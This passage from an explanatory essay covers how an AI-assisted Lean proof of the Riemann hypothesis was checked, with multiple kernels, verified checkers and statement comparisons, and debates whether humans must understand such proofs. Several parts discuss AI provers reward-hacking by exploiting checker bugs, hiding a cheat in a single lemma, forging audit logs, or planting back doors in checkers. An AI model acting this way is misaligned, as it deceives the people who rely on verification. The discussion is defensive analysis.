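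The theorem also has nothing to do with programming mistakes. We can prove that a program follows Lean's rules without assuming that Lean is consistent, and nearly all the bugs of 2026 were cases where a program broke those rules. A consistency proof without assumptions wouldn't be worth much anyway, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency.

### What an auditor still has to trust

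Someone who checks a proof with con-leche relies on the set-theoretic assumption, which few mathematicians doubt, and on con-leche's correctness proof. That correctness proof is written in Lean and could in principle exploit a bug in the official kernel. One of the Arena's large test files is an export of con-leche, presumably including the correctness proof. The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean all accept the file. Con-leche does too, but this adds little evidence, because a broken checker might accept its own correctness proof.

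A checker also depends on the software that compiles and runs it. *log who watches the watchers*, a post on the blog kirancodes.me, describes a Claude agent's attack on `lean-zip`, a compression library written in Lean with a proof that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. After more than 105 million automated runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the verified code. But it found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, present in every version up to then, and a way to crash the library's unverified archive parser. Con-leche, also a Lean program, depends on the same runtime. Con-ron uses the Rust compiler instead, so running both gives some protection against a fault in either compiler. It gives less protection against a mistake in their common design, and none against faulty hardware unless the auditor uses a second machine.

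The auditor also has to check what the formal statement means. Con-leche's `--compare` mode can match the theorem in an export against a trusted statement, as an alternative to comparator, but she still has to supply the trusted statement.

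## A worked example: checking the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathlib already contained a trusted statement of the Riemann hypothesis, so auditors of the 2026 proof didn't have to write one. Bernhard Riemann's 1859 hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how far the count of prime numbers can differ from its expected value.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a Lean proof that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes an archive of 175,187 files, containing about 17 million lines and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. The archive came with a four-page note but no paper. Alpöge had drafted a prose version of more than 250,000 pages with Claude, and decided not to publish it. Nobody could referee the proof in the usual way,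 so people had to check the code.

Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean repository. Torres (2026) summarises them in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. They are whether the Lean statement means the same as the theorem on paper, whether the code compiles, whether the finished proof proves that exact statement, and whether the kernel accepts it only because of a bug. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities went through the four questions in order and certified the proof as correct.

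### Mathlib's statement, line by line

Here is Mathlib's definition, with one condition per line and comments added after the dashes:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ)                            -- take any complex number s
    (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)            -- at which the zeta function is 0
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))   -- and which is not a trivial zero
    (_ : s ≠ 1),                       -- and is not 1 either
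    s.re = 1 / 2                       -- conclusion
```

- The third line after the name leaves out −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so *n* + 1 starts at 1, as it should.
- The fourth leaves out *s* = 1, where the zeta function goes to infinity. A Lean function has to return something there, and Mathlib's happens to return about −0.98. So 1 isn't a zero anyway, and the condition is harmless.
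- The conclusion is that the real part of *s* is 1/2. Since `s.re` is a real number, Lean uses ordinary division here. Whole-number division would have given 0.

Since Lean accepted a proof, the main risk is that the statement is too weak. Its conditions exclude only 1 and the negative even integers, so they leave out none of the nontrivial zeros, which all have real parts strictly between 0 and 1. The remaining risk is that `riemannZeta` might be the wrong function.

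The series 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … converges only when the real part of *s* is above 1, where the zeta function has no zeros, so Mathlib has to define the function by other means. That definition is technical, but a reader can skip it and read two theorems instead: the function equals the series wherever the real part of *s* is above 1, and it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. By a standard result in complex analysis, only one function on the plane without the point 1 has both properties.

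*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project behind this statement. The paper appeared in a journal in July 2025, 16 months before Alpöge's announcement. The project also proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, so other people had already used the surrounding definitions for real mathematics.

The dates matter because someone who writes a statement and its proof together can adjust the statement until the proof works, perhaps without noticing. Neither Alpöge nor Claude could do that here.

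There is also a test that avoids the zeta function altogether. In 1984 Guy Robin proved that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the inequality

$$\sigma(n) < e^{\gamma}\, n \log\log n \qquad\text{for all } n > 5040,$$

where σ(*n*) is the sum of the divisors of *n* and γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. Somebody combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formalisation and obtained Robin's inequality in Lean. Maier reports that this combined result passed a full run of comparator. If Mathlib's statement had been too weak, this derivation should have failed. Anyone who distrusts `riemannZeta` can read the inequality instead.

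### Sutherland's checks

The most detailed public record of the first day is by Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists these results as of 22:05 UTC on 20 November:

| Check | Result | What it rules out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compile everything | 175,187 modules, no errors | Missing or broken proofs |
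| List the axioms behind the five main theorems | Only the three standard ones | `sorry`, added assumptions, reliance on compiled calculations |
| Compare library files with the official copies | 8,322 Mathlib files and 378 others identical, byte for byte | An altered Mathlib in which `riemannZeta` means something else |
| Replay every module through Lean's kernel | All 175,187 accepted | Theorems that a metaprogram added without a kernel check |
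| Check the export with nanoda | Accepted in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads | Kernel bugs that nanoda doesn't share; corrupted objects in compiled files |
| Check the export with con-leche | 1,468,418 declarations accepted in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads | Any false proof, if con-leche's own correctness proof holds |
| Match the statements with con-leche's `--compare` mode | All five match | A theorem that only looks like the right one |
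| Check the compiled modules with lean4lean | All 175,187 accepted | Errors in the official kernel that lean4lean didn't inherit |

The build finished at 16:43 UTC and the last check in the table at about 21:55. Most of the evidence was therefore available within a few hours, although Sutherland evidently had a powerful machine. A build on a high-end cloud server took 21 hours, according to Jay (2026) in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

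Sutherland used Lean 4.33.1, which contains the fixes for the kernel bugs that OpenAI's models found in August. But it is the last stable version with the string bug that Trail of Bits used to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in September. The axiom list rules out that exploit, which would have added a fourth axiom.

Five modules initially exceeded lean4lean's default step limit, but passed once Sutherland raised it. They contain calculations that the author had handed directly to the kernel, skipping the evaluation Lean normally does beforehand. That is legitimate, but it leaves the kernel as the only safeguard, which is a good reason to use several kernels. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that come with Lean 4.36 could not check the proof because they didn't support one of its types, which has a constructor that takes a function returning values of the type being defined. The development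 version of con-leche could handle that type, and by 22 November con-ron had accepted the proof too.

When Sutherland updated the page, the official kernel was still checking the export, and a full run of comparator was also unfinished. Comparator had already matched the statements and checked the axioms, but its kernels hadn't finished. The official kernels use a single thread, so they need many hours for a 62-gigabyte file.

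The communities' certification of 21 November lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export, but Maier still counted its runs on the export as unfinished on the morning of the 22nd. Perhaps another volunteer's run had ended, or the communities meant the replay of the compiled modules. They may also have counted the run on Robin's inequality, which had to check everything the inequality depends on, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. By then the official kernel had accepted every module and several other checkers had accepted the export, so the gap was small. But Buzzard had said he was waiting for the comparator run, and anyone with the same standard had to wait longer than the certification suggests.

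### What the checks still assume

A hostile proof could have attacked Sutherland's computer during the build. A later build in a sandbox, cut off from the network and the rest of the machine, produced an identical export file. By 21 November, dozens of people had compiled the code and got the same file. Sutherland also posted the file for download, so anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can check it without compiling or running any of the author's code.

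These repetitions also make a forged result harder to hide. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a programming agent from the company whose AI had helped write the proof. In principle, the agent could have forged a log to make the proof appear to pass. Nothing suggests that it did, and the forgery would also have had to fool people who ran other programs on other machines. For a proof with fewer volunteers, it would be better if the author's own AI didn't run the audit.

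A bug in one kernel can't explain the results, because the proof passed at least five checkers written by different people. Jay mentions two more, Tenet in C# and tenet-jvm in Java. An author could in principle hide a separate trick for each program, as happened with two checkers in the Collatz case. The two verified checkers, con-leche and con-ron, are the strongest safeguard against this. Trusting them still requires assumptions about set theory, compilers and hardware, but these are much weaker than the assumptions readers normally make when they trust a referee who has read a long paper once.

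Breitner recalls that con-leche was brand new when the community used it. In the summer, before con-leche existed, the same volunteers would have had to rely on checkers in which people were still finding bugs.

### The generalised hypothesis

Alpöge's archive also contains a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which multiply each term of the zeta function's series by a weight. Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) gives an example in which the weight is 1 for numbers that leave remainder 1 after division by 4, −1 for those that leave remainder 3, and 0 for even numbers. The series becomes 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …, and its zeros control how evenly the primes split between remainders 1 and 3.

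This result needed its own check of the statement. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows that the ordinary hypothesis uses Mathlib's definition, while a file in the submission defines the other four propositions. The general one amounts to roughly this:

```lean
∀ (N : ℕ) [NeZero N] (χ : DirichletCharacter ℂ N) (s : ℂ),
  χ.LFunction s = 0 → 0 < s.re → s.re < 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
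```

`N` is the number to divide by, `NeZero` is the condition that `N` isn't 0, and χ is the system of weights. The statement uses Mathlib's own L-function. It covers only zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1, instead of listing the exceptions as Mathlib does for the zeta function.

The restriction is necessary. If the weights are 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones, then

$$L(s,\chi) = (1 - 2^{-s})\,\zeta(s).$$

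The first factor is zero whenever 2ˢ = 1, which happens at infinitely many points with real part 0, so a statement that excluded only the negative even numbers and 1 would be false. Restricting the statement to the strip also loses nothing, because mathematicians already know all the zeros outside it.

Con-leche's comparison covered all five theorems, but it establishes less about these four. The comparison fails unless the trusted file defines the propositions exactly as the submission does, so passing shows only that the submission proves the propositions it displays. A person still has to decide whether they are the right ones. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, addressed that question in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), where he posted the five theorems exactly as they appear in Lean and explained why they express the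 two hypotheses.

Rubinstein also repeated the main checks on Waterloo's servers, starting from the published archive and again using Claude Code. By 21 November all 175,187 modules had compiled, Lean's kernel had accepted each of them in a replay, and nanoda had checked 1,484,729 declarations without an error. The axiom list again contained only the three standard axioms. Rubinstein published the scripts and a dated log that includes the problems that came up.

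The communities' certification covers only the ordinary Riemann hypothesis, which Naru News noted was still the case on 26 November. The code for the general version had passed the same programs, so the difference is in who had vetted the statements. Mathlib's experts had worked with the statement of the ordinary hypothesis for years, whereas only a few people had examined the statements for the general version, and only for days. Those statements are short and use Mathlib's vocabulary, though, so a number theorist who knows some Lean could read them in an afternoon.

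"Generalised" also has a limited meaning here. Many mathematicians apply the name to much broader families of L-functions, which the archive doesn't cover.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Volunteers soon tried to shorten the code. According to Jay, a project called rh-trim found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the archive. The rest builds the tools the argument needs, many of them established theories missing from Mathlib. The project then looked for code that the main theorems never use. Removing it would have shortened the code by at most 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled.

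On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, posted a version he had made with colleagues and Claude. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines of code, less than half a per cent of the original, and the readable edition has about 300,000 lines, along with documentation and a guide. Claude wrote all the code and documentation, while the people gave directions and suggestions.

Sernau said he couldn't reveal much about the method, but he described its main idea. He expanded the definitions until he had one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications, and then packed the result into definitions again. In the original, a redundant step could be spread over several files, so nobody working on one file at a time would see it. Expanding the definitions put the pieces next to each other. Some parts needed new arguments. For example, the new version drops everything related to Vandiver's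 conjecture, a statement about certain number systems built from roots of unity.

Anthropic's researchers had more computing power than most people, but the task didn't strictly require it. Jay quotes a user who had already rewritten about 70% of the proof, in 35,000 lines, when Sernau's version appeared. The user was working with a single agent running OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol on a $100 subscription.

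The shorter proof is much easier to check. With Mathlib already compiled, it builds in one to two hours on a machine with 12 cores and 24 gigabytes of memory. Rubinstein checked the compact edition by 26 November. All 794 modules compiled and passed the replay, and the proof used the same three axioms. He also ran comparator in its `--paranoid` mode, which uses six kernels: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche, con-ron and two versions of Lean's own kernel. The run took five hours. All six kernels accepted the proof, and comparator confirmed that the five statements matched.

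Rubinstein ran comparator without its sandbox because Waterloo's cluster doesn't allow it. That run alone would leave a serious gap, but Sutherland ran the same test with the sandbox and reached the same verdict.

This second proof also supports the first result, because its theorems are identical to the original ones. If the original had depended on an obscure kernel bug, Sernau and Claude would have had to preserve that dependence through a thorough rewrite or replace it with real mathematics. The two proofs share ideas, but they differ enough to make a technical accident very unlikely.

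### What people knew about the argument

On 21 November the people checking the proof knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true, given the usual axioms, but they knew much less about why. According to Maier, nobody could explain the whole proof, including Alpöge, who wrote that he hadn't yet mastered large parts of it.

They did have an outline. Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into 14 components and starts from this quantity:

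$$G(y) = \sum_{n\le y}\Lambda(n)\left(\frac{y}{n}-1\right) - y\log y + (1+\gamma)\,y .$$

Λ(*n*) is log *p* if *n* is a power of a prime *p*, and 0 otherwise, so *G* measures how far the primes deviate from their expected distribution. A zero of the zeta function with real part σ adds to *G* a wave whose height grows like *y*^σ. If some σ were above 1/2, *G* would sometimes rise well above √*y*.

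The proof gives an upper bound of about that size for suitable combinations of such sums. For every small ε > 0, it shows that there are arbitrarily large *Y* for which the combination is at most *x*^(1/2+9ε) for all *x* from *Y* to *Y*^(3/2). This excludes zeros to the right of the critical line, and the symmetry of the zeta function then excludes them on the left.

Naskręcki's project checked the step from the ceiling to the Riemann hypothesis separately, with the ceiling as an explicit assumption. Analysts already understand this kind of reasoning. The hard part is proving the ceiling, which uses a chain of about √*x* "theta lifts". Each lift turns highly symmetric functions of one kind into functions with a different symmetry. Maier reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of using this chain. The Lean kernels had accepted this part of the proof along with the rest, but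 people had read only some of it step by step.

Rubinstein tried to write the argument in the style of classical number theory, with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. His draft grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 the next day. It deduces the Riemann hypothesis from the main inequality and reduces that inequality to 13 hypotheses, but doesn't prove any of them outright. The draft alone therefore gives only a conditional result, while the Lean code has no such gaps.

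It was also unclear on 21 November how far the method would extend. On 29 November, *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (Axiom Math, 2026) adapted it to the zeta functions of a large class of number systems. Within nine days, therefore, a person or an AI system had understood the argument well enough to adapt it. The Lean code for this extension covers less than Alpöge's. It assumes three results from the literature, so Buzzard's third question has a different answer here. The code proves only that the theorem follows if those three results are correct.

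## Whether a human must understand the proof

By 21 November 2026, several checkers had accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody could explain. According to Torres, Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine had written on the day of the announcement that if the code passed its checks, mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it.

Some people think they should wait until somebody understands a proof before accepting it. They may doubt that the proof is correct, or think that even a correct proof is of little use until somebody understands it. Better checkers could remove the doubt about correctness, but even perfect ones would not resolve the objection about usefulness.

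### The case for a human reader

Kevin Buzzard's post on Xena describes people who argue that a Lean check tells us very little, because Lean has had a soundness bug and could have more, and because AI systems reward-hack. Buzzard thinks this goes too far, but the argument has a more careful version. When a kernel accepts a file, we learn directly only that this program accepted this file. If the author is honest, that is excellent evidence of a valid proof, because an invalid one would get through only by a rare accident. But reinforcement learning rewards a prover for acceptance, so if the checker has a flaw within the prover's reach, training pushes the prover towards exploiting it. A second checker may have the same flaw.

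A mathematician who follows the argument also makes mistakes, but different mistakes from a proof checker. She gets tired or skips a case that looks routine. She is unlikely to go wrong exactly where a kernel's programmer forgot to check a type, and nobody trained the prover to fool her. Her agreement is therefore evidence that another program might not provide.

Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow at the Université du Québec à Montréal, reaches a similar position with a different argument in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He starts from Descartes' method of accepting nothing until he was entirely convinced of it. This is too strict for most of life, but Friedman thinks mathematicians can follow it because their objects are abstract. He also draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover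 and a sceptic who concedes only when compelled. In Friedman's account, Lean mechanises the sceptic. He believes theorems that Lean has verified, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority" and says he doesn't know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

He illustrates what he wants from a proof with an example from the mathematician David Bessis. A straight line can meet a circle in at most two points. Anyone who doubts this can try to picture a line that meets it in three, and the attempt convinces them. Someone who believes the claim for that reason doesn't need to worry about kernel bugs.

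Friedman's standard makes sense for deciding what one person knows, but it is too strict as a rule for what mathematicians may accept as a group. Most people who cite Fermat's Last Theorem have never worked through Andrew Wiles's proof, so by this standard they don't know the theorem either. A Lean check is also a better authority than an expert's word, since anyone with a large enough computer can repeat it. The argument that human errors are independent of a checker's errors seems stronger, but it supports requiring human understanding only if a reader would notice an exploit.

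### How a reader could notice an exploit

A crude exploit has roughly this shape:

```lean
theorem trick : False := ...        -- a strange construction

theorem collatz_is_false : ¬ CollatzConjecture := trick.elim
theorem collatz_is_true  :   CollatzConjecture := trick.elim
```

A reader looking for the hard part of the proof would find no lemma about halving and tripling numbers. A real disproof of the Collatz conjecture would have to give a number that never reaches 1, or at least argue that one exists. The construction inside `trick` would also look odd, because a proof about whole numbers has no obvious use for an inductive type with a badly typed label.

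She could also test whether the same argument would disprove a similar statement that is known to be true. Suppose the rule for odd numbers were "add 1" instead of "multiply by 3 and add 1". Every number would then reach 1, as in 5, 6, 3, 4, 2, 1, because an odd number above 1 gets smaller within two steps. A disproof that still works after this change must be wrong. She can run this test by editing the definition and compiling again, without understanding why the Collatz conjecture is hard.

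People have caught fake proofs by reading them, as Wang Jingting did with the two from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, one of which never used its main assumption. Those proofs were short, though, and a list of their axioms would have exposed them as well.

An exploit would be much harder to spot if a prover stuck on one lemma out of 800,000 used it only there and proved the rest validly. If that lemma were true, every statement in the development would be true, and someone who read only the statements would find nothing wrong. Changing a definition wouldn't expose the cheat either, because the validly proved lemmas would stop compiling first. The only remaining sign would be a hard lemma whose proof contains too little, and only a specialist who looked at that lemma would see it. This is also the most plausible way for an AI prover to cheat, since people mostly ask provers for theorems they expect to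 be true.

Odd-looking code is weak evidence of an exploit in a proof of that size. Levent Alpöge's archive contains a type that the released versions of both verified checkers couldn't handle. The type turned out to be legitimate, but a suspicious reader might have spent days on it.

A referee could follow every line of a paper that comes with Lean code and still miss an exploit, because the exploit would be in the code. The Lean proof may also use a different argument from the paper, as Bastounis and colleagues showed. To find the exploit, the referee would have to understand the formal proof itself, which is usually far longer.

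### The case against requiring one

Angela Collier, an astrophysicist and science communicator, mocked Alpöge's announcement on Bluesky, writing in the voice of someone who wants credit for an AI's work: "It's 250,000 pages so you cannot check it." In *When science communicators spread misinformation*, sunshowers (2026) points out that the joke works only if nobody can check the proof, and people can. Mathematicians used to establish that a theorem was true and understand why in the same process, but formal systems are meant to separate the two.

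The standard definition of a formal proof already separates checking a proof from understanding it. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) credits this definition to David Hilbert. The definition does not mention a reader, and somebody could check every step without knowing what any of the statements were about.

The most obvious objection to requiring a human reader is the amount of reading. Alpöge's archive has around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. At one a minute, eight hours a day, reading them would take about seven years of working days, and a lemma in modern number theory takes longer than a minute to understand. Future proofs may be longer still. Hales mentions a project to formalise all known mathematics, whose founder asks people to imagine the next trillion lines of code. The objection is weaker for proofs that somebody has shortened. The compact version of the Riemann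 proof has about 76,000 lines, which would take 158 working days at a line a minute. A team of specialists could manage that, even if understanding the proof took several times as long.

Human readers also make mistakes, although they did find the flaw in Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* recounts that a reviewer spotted it during peer review and that Wiles needed another year to repair the argument. In a 2020 blog post quoted in Commelin's slides (2023), the mathematician Peter Scholze wrote that he once had a full proof of the weight-monodromy conjecture, a problem in arithmetic geometry, that "passed the judgment of some top mathematicians" but turned out to contain a fatal mistake. He had also twice received full marks for wrong solutions in selection exams for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

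After years of work, the referees of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then organised a formal proof to remove the remaining doubt.

On 20 November, the day Alpöge published his proof, Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that also set out to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Masullo had written it without AI, and the number theorist Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, according to Torres, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models. Alpöge's proof was correct, although nobody could read it. The comparison is unusually direct, but a single pair of proofs can't settle much, and the people who found the problems were themselves reading an argument. Still, after this it is hard to maintain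 that a readable proof is automatically safer.

If a proof might exploit the checker, it also makes sense to test for that directly. A verified checker's correctness theorem covers every lemma in the file, including any that no specialist would think to read. Even someone who understood the mathematics perfectly could not detect corrupted memory. De Moura explains that Lean's most thorough check also runs a version of the official kernel with extra memory protection, which stops with an error when memory becomes corrupted.

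Even people who are very suspicious of AI-written mathematics often accept checking by a proof assistant. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, a category theorist says she will never trust a language model to give her a proof that she can't verify herself. She then recommends proof assistants as a way to find out which proofs to trust.

### What people have to understand instead

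Randy Pollack proposed a compromise long before AI systems wrote proofs. His *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1998) starts from the premise, which Friedman would probably accept, that nobody comes to believe a theorem without some personal experience of understanding. Pollack asked readers to imagine being offered a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. No such proof existed then, and it would be too long to read with any confidence. He suggested that the reader instead understand the formal statement, its definitions, and a checker simple enough to inspect. The checker determines whether the file is a valid proof, and the reader judges whether the theorem is the one she cares about.

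Pollack admitted that this is still not quite like reading a proof in a journal, because it relies on facts about the physical world, such as whether the computer ran the program correctly. But a long conventional proof also relies on somebody's memory. Scholze said he couldn't keep all the objects of one of his own proofs in his "RAM", and he suspected that readers had the same problem.

Many people now hold a version of this view. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) recommends that people check only the short, readable part of an argument and leave the long mechanical part to a formal system. Lecture notes from MIT say that people can use a Mathlib theorem with full confidence without fully understanding its proof, but that they remain responsible for whether the statement is the intended one.

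In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, El Louadi (2026) measured how much a human still has to read. For the ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026, the formal proofs take up 20.6 megabytes, 379 times as much as the 55.6 kilobytes of statements that a human has to audit. The statements would fill fewer than 30 printed pages, but they rely on 218 definitions written for these results, so only an expert can judge them. Four weeks after the release, people were still arguing over whether one of the ten formalisations had the intended meaning. By contrast, when an OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture of Erdős in May, five mathematicians published, on the same day, a version they had verified themselves. El Louadi concludes that when checking proofs takes no effort, the work moves to the few experts who read statements.

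Recent versions of the compromise tend to leave out Pollack's other requirement, that somebody should understand the checker. Hales sees a problem here. He values mathematics for its consistency and "unparalleled reliability", so he has more reason than most to welcome formal proofs. But according to *陶哲轩在“害怕”什么？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, he also asks how anyone could show that the AI systems that have searched Lean's kernel for bugs left no hidden flaw or back door behind.

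For repairs to the official kernel, part of the answer is that people can read them, because the kernel is tiny compared with the proofs it checks. Joachim Breitner, for example, reviewed the fix for the Collatz bug before it was added. The verified checker con-leche is a harder case. It is meant to protect mathematicians from AI systems, but de Moura writes that an AI system, Claude, both implemented it and proved it consistent, under Breitner's heavy supervision.

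This is less circular than it sounds, because a logician can read the theorem about con-leche, and the definitions it relies on, without reading Claude's proof. The theorem is that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. If Claude had put in a back door that let con-leche accept a contradiction, the theorem would be false, and Claude would have needed a second exploit to get the false theorem past the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean. Pollack's advice therefore works for the checker too, provided that somebody reads the statement of its correctness theorem as carefully as they would read the Riemann hypothesis.

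### A false proof and a true one

The Collatz "disproof" of July 2026 is a good test of these rules because it was false and the checkers accepted it. Someone who followed the short form of the compromise would have believed it. The Collatz conjecture takes only a few lines to state, so a reader could have confirmed the statement in minutes and then seen two separate checkers accept the proof.

Kiran Gopinathan exposed the proof by reducing it to a small proof of `False`. This is close to the test for an argument that proves too much, and it supports the idea that people should look inside a surprising proof. But the work required knowledge of Lean's kernel, and there is no sign that it required any knowledge of the Collatz sequence. Someone looking for the mathematical idea would have found none, and would still have needed a Lean expert to explain why the checkers accepted the proof.

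Under the opposite rule, mathematicians would have to understand a proof before accepting it. They would then have withheld acceptance from the correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis, possibly for a long time. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose reaction Torres summarises, expected that distilling its ideas would take years.

Even so, people had some idea of how the proof worked. In the note announcing it, Alpöge explained where the main idea comes from. Number theorists have long known how to prove the analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for function fields, in which polynomials play the role of whole numbers. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, uses functions that vanish many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this "multiplicity", and Alpöge's proof uses a long chain of theta lifts to imitate it. From this, an expert could see where the difficulty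 was and why the new proof might overcome it, without opening any Lean files.

An outline like that is quick to read and gives some protection against a crude exploit, but it wouldn't protect against a cheat on a single lemma, and it may not describe the code accurately. Alpöge's note also contains a Claude-compiled timeline of the discovery. He warned that he was partly paraphrasing a summary outside his expertise and that it "might make zero sense".

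Requiring a human to understand the whole proof to establish that it is correct looks too strict now that verified checkers exist. The requirement was more reasonable in July, before they existed. It is still a sensible precaution when the verified checkers neither accept nor reject a proof, especially if the result is unexpected.

### What mathematicians want besides correctness

Terence Tao's main concern about unreadable proofs is different. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed three AI-assisted results from 20 November in order of how "digested" they were:

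- The Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can develop a singularity in finite time. This result had a proof that people could read.
- The Navier–Stokes equations can do the same, even without an outside force. Here the paper was technically readable and the strategy was clear: compute an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution lies close to it. But somebody still had to write the argument up properly.
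- The generalised Riemann hypothesis had only its enormous Lean proof. Tao expected digestion to take some time, though he noted that there was at least a human author to talk to.

Tao was ranking the three by how much other mathematicians could already learn from them, not by how certain they were, since all three came with Lean proofs.

In *Discussion*, a 2025 thread by Buzzard, Rute and colleagues on the Lean community's chat site, Tao argued that a machine-generated proof can pass every test and still lack the "penumbra" of insight that people gain while searching for one. People try strategies that fail, compare their work with earlier results, and change the notation until it suits the problem, and some of what they learn shapes how they write the proof. Eric Vergo replied that, unlike humans, AI systems leave a complete record of their failed attempts. Tao agreed that such records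 had been valuable in his own work with an AI system, and were sometimes more interesting than the final results.

In *After Math*, a guest post on Tao's blog, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a logical notion of proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which gives people ideas they can use. In their view, a mathematical problem isn't solved until there is a proof of both kinds. They are equally critical when a mathematician offers a grand idea without enough detail to establish the result, so that other people can't safely build on it. But they agree that a Lean proof "secures certainty", so they don't treat human understanding as a test of correctness.

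How much the missing explanation matters depends on why people wanted the answer. Tao (2026) discussed the Navier–Stokes problem on Mastodon in September, a few days before OpenAI announced its result. Engineers and weather forecasters already know from experience what their simulations can and can't do, so a theorem about singularities wouldn't radically change their work. Most of its value would be in the methods people developed to prove it. He feared that a mainly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

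*Verification Is Not Knowledge* (Hullman, 2026) describes another of Tao's examples, this one from medicine. An AI system produces a cancer treatment with a formal certificate of correctness, and the treatment passes a large clinical trial, but no human understands how the system found it. Tao asks whether people would be comfortable taking it. Critics answered that a patient with advanced cancer obviously would. They are right about the patient, who only has to decide whether the treatment works, but a researcher who wanted to adapt it to a different cancer would be in a much worse position. Similarly, a mathematician who didn't understand a proof of the Riemann hypothesis could still apply the result, but would have much more trouble extending the proof.

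Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, likens mathematicians to both the telescope and the astronomer. With AI, someone else's instrument can deliver a result that mathematicians have to interpret. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, says he shares his colleagues' fears for their jobs but doesn't want people to confuse those fears with the aim of research. He argues that mathematicians should protect the human ability to understand and explore mathematics, but shouldn't keep problems unsolved to preserve a familiar way of working. He thinks the goal should be to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whoever makes the discoveries.

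The category theorist Emily Riehl started the 2025 discussion with a proposal that would enforce both aims. AI-generated mathematics would count as a proof only if it came with a formal verification and an explanation in natural language. She deliberately set a higher standard than for human work. Human authors can often supply a missing argument when asked, she says, and their theorems are often true even when the written proof contains a mistake. Under her rule, Alpöge's archive would not yet have counted as a proof when he released it.

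Timothy Chow, another participant, objected that a proof's origin shouldn't matter once somebody has vetted it properly. He also feared that people would lie about using AI if admitting it meant months of work with a proof assistant. Jason Rute had already met a mathematician who hadn't disclosed that the key idea for his thesis came from a language model.

A year later, AI systems could do much of the formalising, so the formal half of Riehl's rule had become far easier to satisfy. The explanation is now the harder part to supply, and a long text in English doesn't necessarily provide one. Alpöge could have attached the 250,000 pages that he and Claude had drafted, but he found that Theorem 1 began with the observation that a real number different from 1/2 must be greater or less than 1/2.

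## How far AI-written proofs fit the libraries

People who want to build on a Lean proof need a correct theorem, definitions and lemmas that work in other proofs, and somebody to repair the code when Lean or Mathlib changes. AI systems are much better at finishing a proof than at writing reusable definitions and lemmas or maintaining the code, although the gap narrowed during 2026.

### One theorem and 62 definitions

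*Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (Ilin and Nugent, 2026) follows one AI-written proof through expert review and revision. The proof is of Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, from algebraic geometry: on a suitable space of dimension *d*, certain invariants called cohomology groups are zero in every degree above *d*. Ilin and Nugent wrote the Lean statement by hand and gave Anthropic's Claude Code a textbook proof to follow. Nine days later, in early April 2026, it had produced about 5,000 lines with no `sorry`. One of the two, a Mathlib expert, then spent a week reviewing the result as library code.

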